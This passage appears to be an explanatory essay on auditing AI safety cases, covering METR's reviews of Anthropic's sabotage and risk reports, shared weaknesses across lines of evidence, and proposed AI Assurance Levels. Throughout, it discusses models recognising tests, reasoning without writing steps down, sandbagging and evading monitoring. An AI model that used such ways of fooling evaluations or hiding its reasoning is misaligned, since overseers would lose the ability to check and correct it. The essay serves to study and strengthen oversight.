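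Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no precise probability because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. An auditor therefore can't compare the conclusion with a numerical limit, as an aviation regulator would, but can check whether it follows from the evidence.

METR asked that and found a gap. The claim about goals relied heavily on an alignment assessment, which would be weaker evidence if Opus 4 had recognised it as a test. Anthropic replied in effect that a model so bad at hiding complex reasoning would have shown that it recognised the test. METR pointed out that recognising a test may not take complex reasoning, and that a model might learn to do it without writing anything down. The claim about hiding therefore didn't answer the objection to the claim about goals. This is a useful criticism,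 and thousands more clean tests would not have revealed the gap.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. But a safety case that relies on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards.

METR also tested some of the facts behind the argument by giving Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Over the whole review, the number of significant issues METR raised fell from six to three.

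Much of METR's other evidence was weaker by an auditor's standards because it came from asking Anthropic. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had done only one such interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing the training had used.

### Later sabotage and risk reports

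In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 presented the disputed point, that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, as a separate claim. This was an improvement because reviewers could now challenge the claim directly. METR (2026) did so, and its main disagreement was again that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

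METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence, but they come too late to inform a decision about release. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, five weeks without a major incident also give, on their own, only even odds of another five.

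The later reports cover more topics. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on how the company monitored training and on particular abilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing down the steps. Anthropic's company-wide risk report of February 2026 also includes the argument about sabotage, along with one about automated research. METR found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

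According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company used its next risk report to disclose an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and to change its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any safety case that assumed complete classifier coverage during those months had a false premise. Checking that a classifier is running is also among the easiest tests for an auditor, who can send marked requests like those used to check logs.

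Safety cases have other weaknesses. The company chooses which pathways to include, and it usually wants to release the model. Several lines of evidence may also share a flaw. If three lines each have a 10 percent chance of being misleading, and they are independent, all three will mislead only once in 1,000 cases. But if all three mislead whenever the model recognises tests, and there is a 5 percent chance that it does, they will all mislead in at least 5 percent of cases.

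Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so where one team makes a mistake, another is more likely to make one too. Lines of evidence in a safety case can also share a weakness, so a reviewer should check whether each would still hold if the model were good at recognising tests.

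### Four levels of assurance

How thoroughly a reviewer can check a safety case depends on their access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
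| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety cases, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
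| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal safety communications, and any system or decision the auditor chooses | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, the hardware itself, and facilities at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

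The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit if the proposal succeeded. However, the paper also recommends finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit.

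In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

Much of the missing technology concerns computing power. To rule out a secret model, an auditor must account for what all the company's chips were doing, which the proposal describes as technically difficult. AAL-3 would use cryptographic records that tie a finished model to the training run that produced it. AAL-4 would add chips that can prove what software they run, and auditors would take some of them apart to look for tampering. AAL-4 would also use several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for employees who report hidden computing.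 Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic resembles AAL-3 in being continuous, but it falls short of full access, since Anthropic still withholds some information.

The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a company to deceive its auditor, which is a different problem from a model that deceives the company. Brundage and colleagues do include some work on the model itself. At AAL-2, auditors use its internals to look for sandbagging, and at AAL-3 they do extensive interpretability research. But the paper lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty at AAL-3. More access also doesn't make rare failures common enough to sample. An AAL-4 audit could confirm that a company had run every test it reported, on the right model and with nothing left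 out, and the model could still have recognised that it was being tested.
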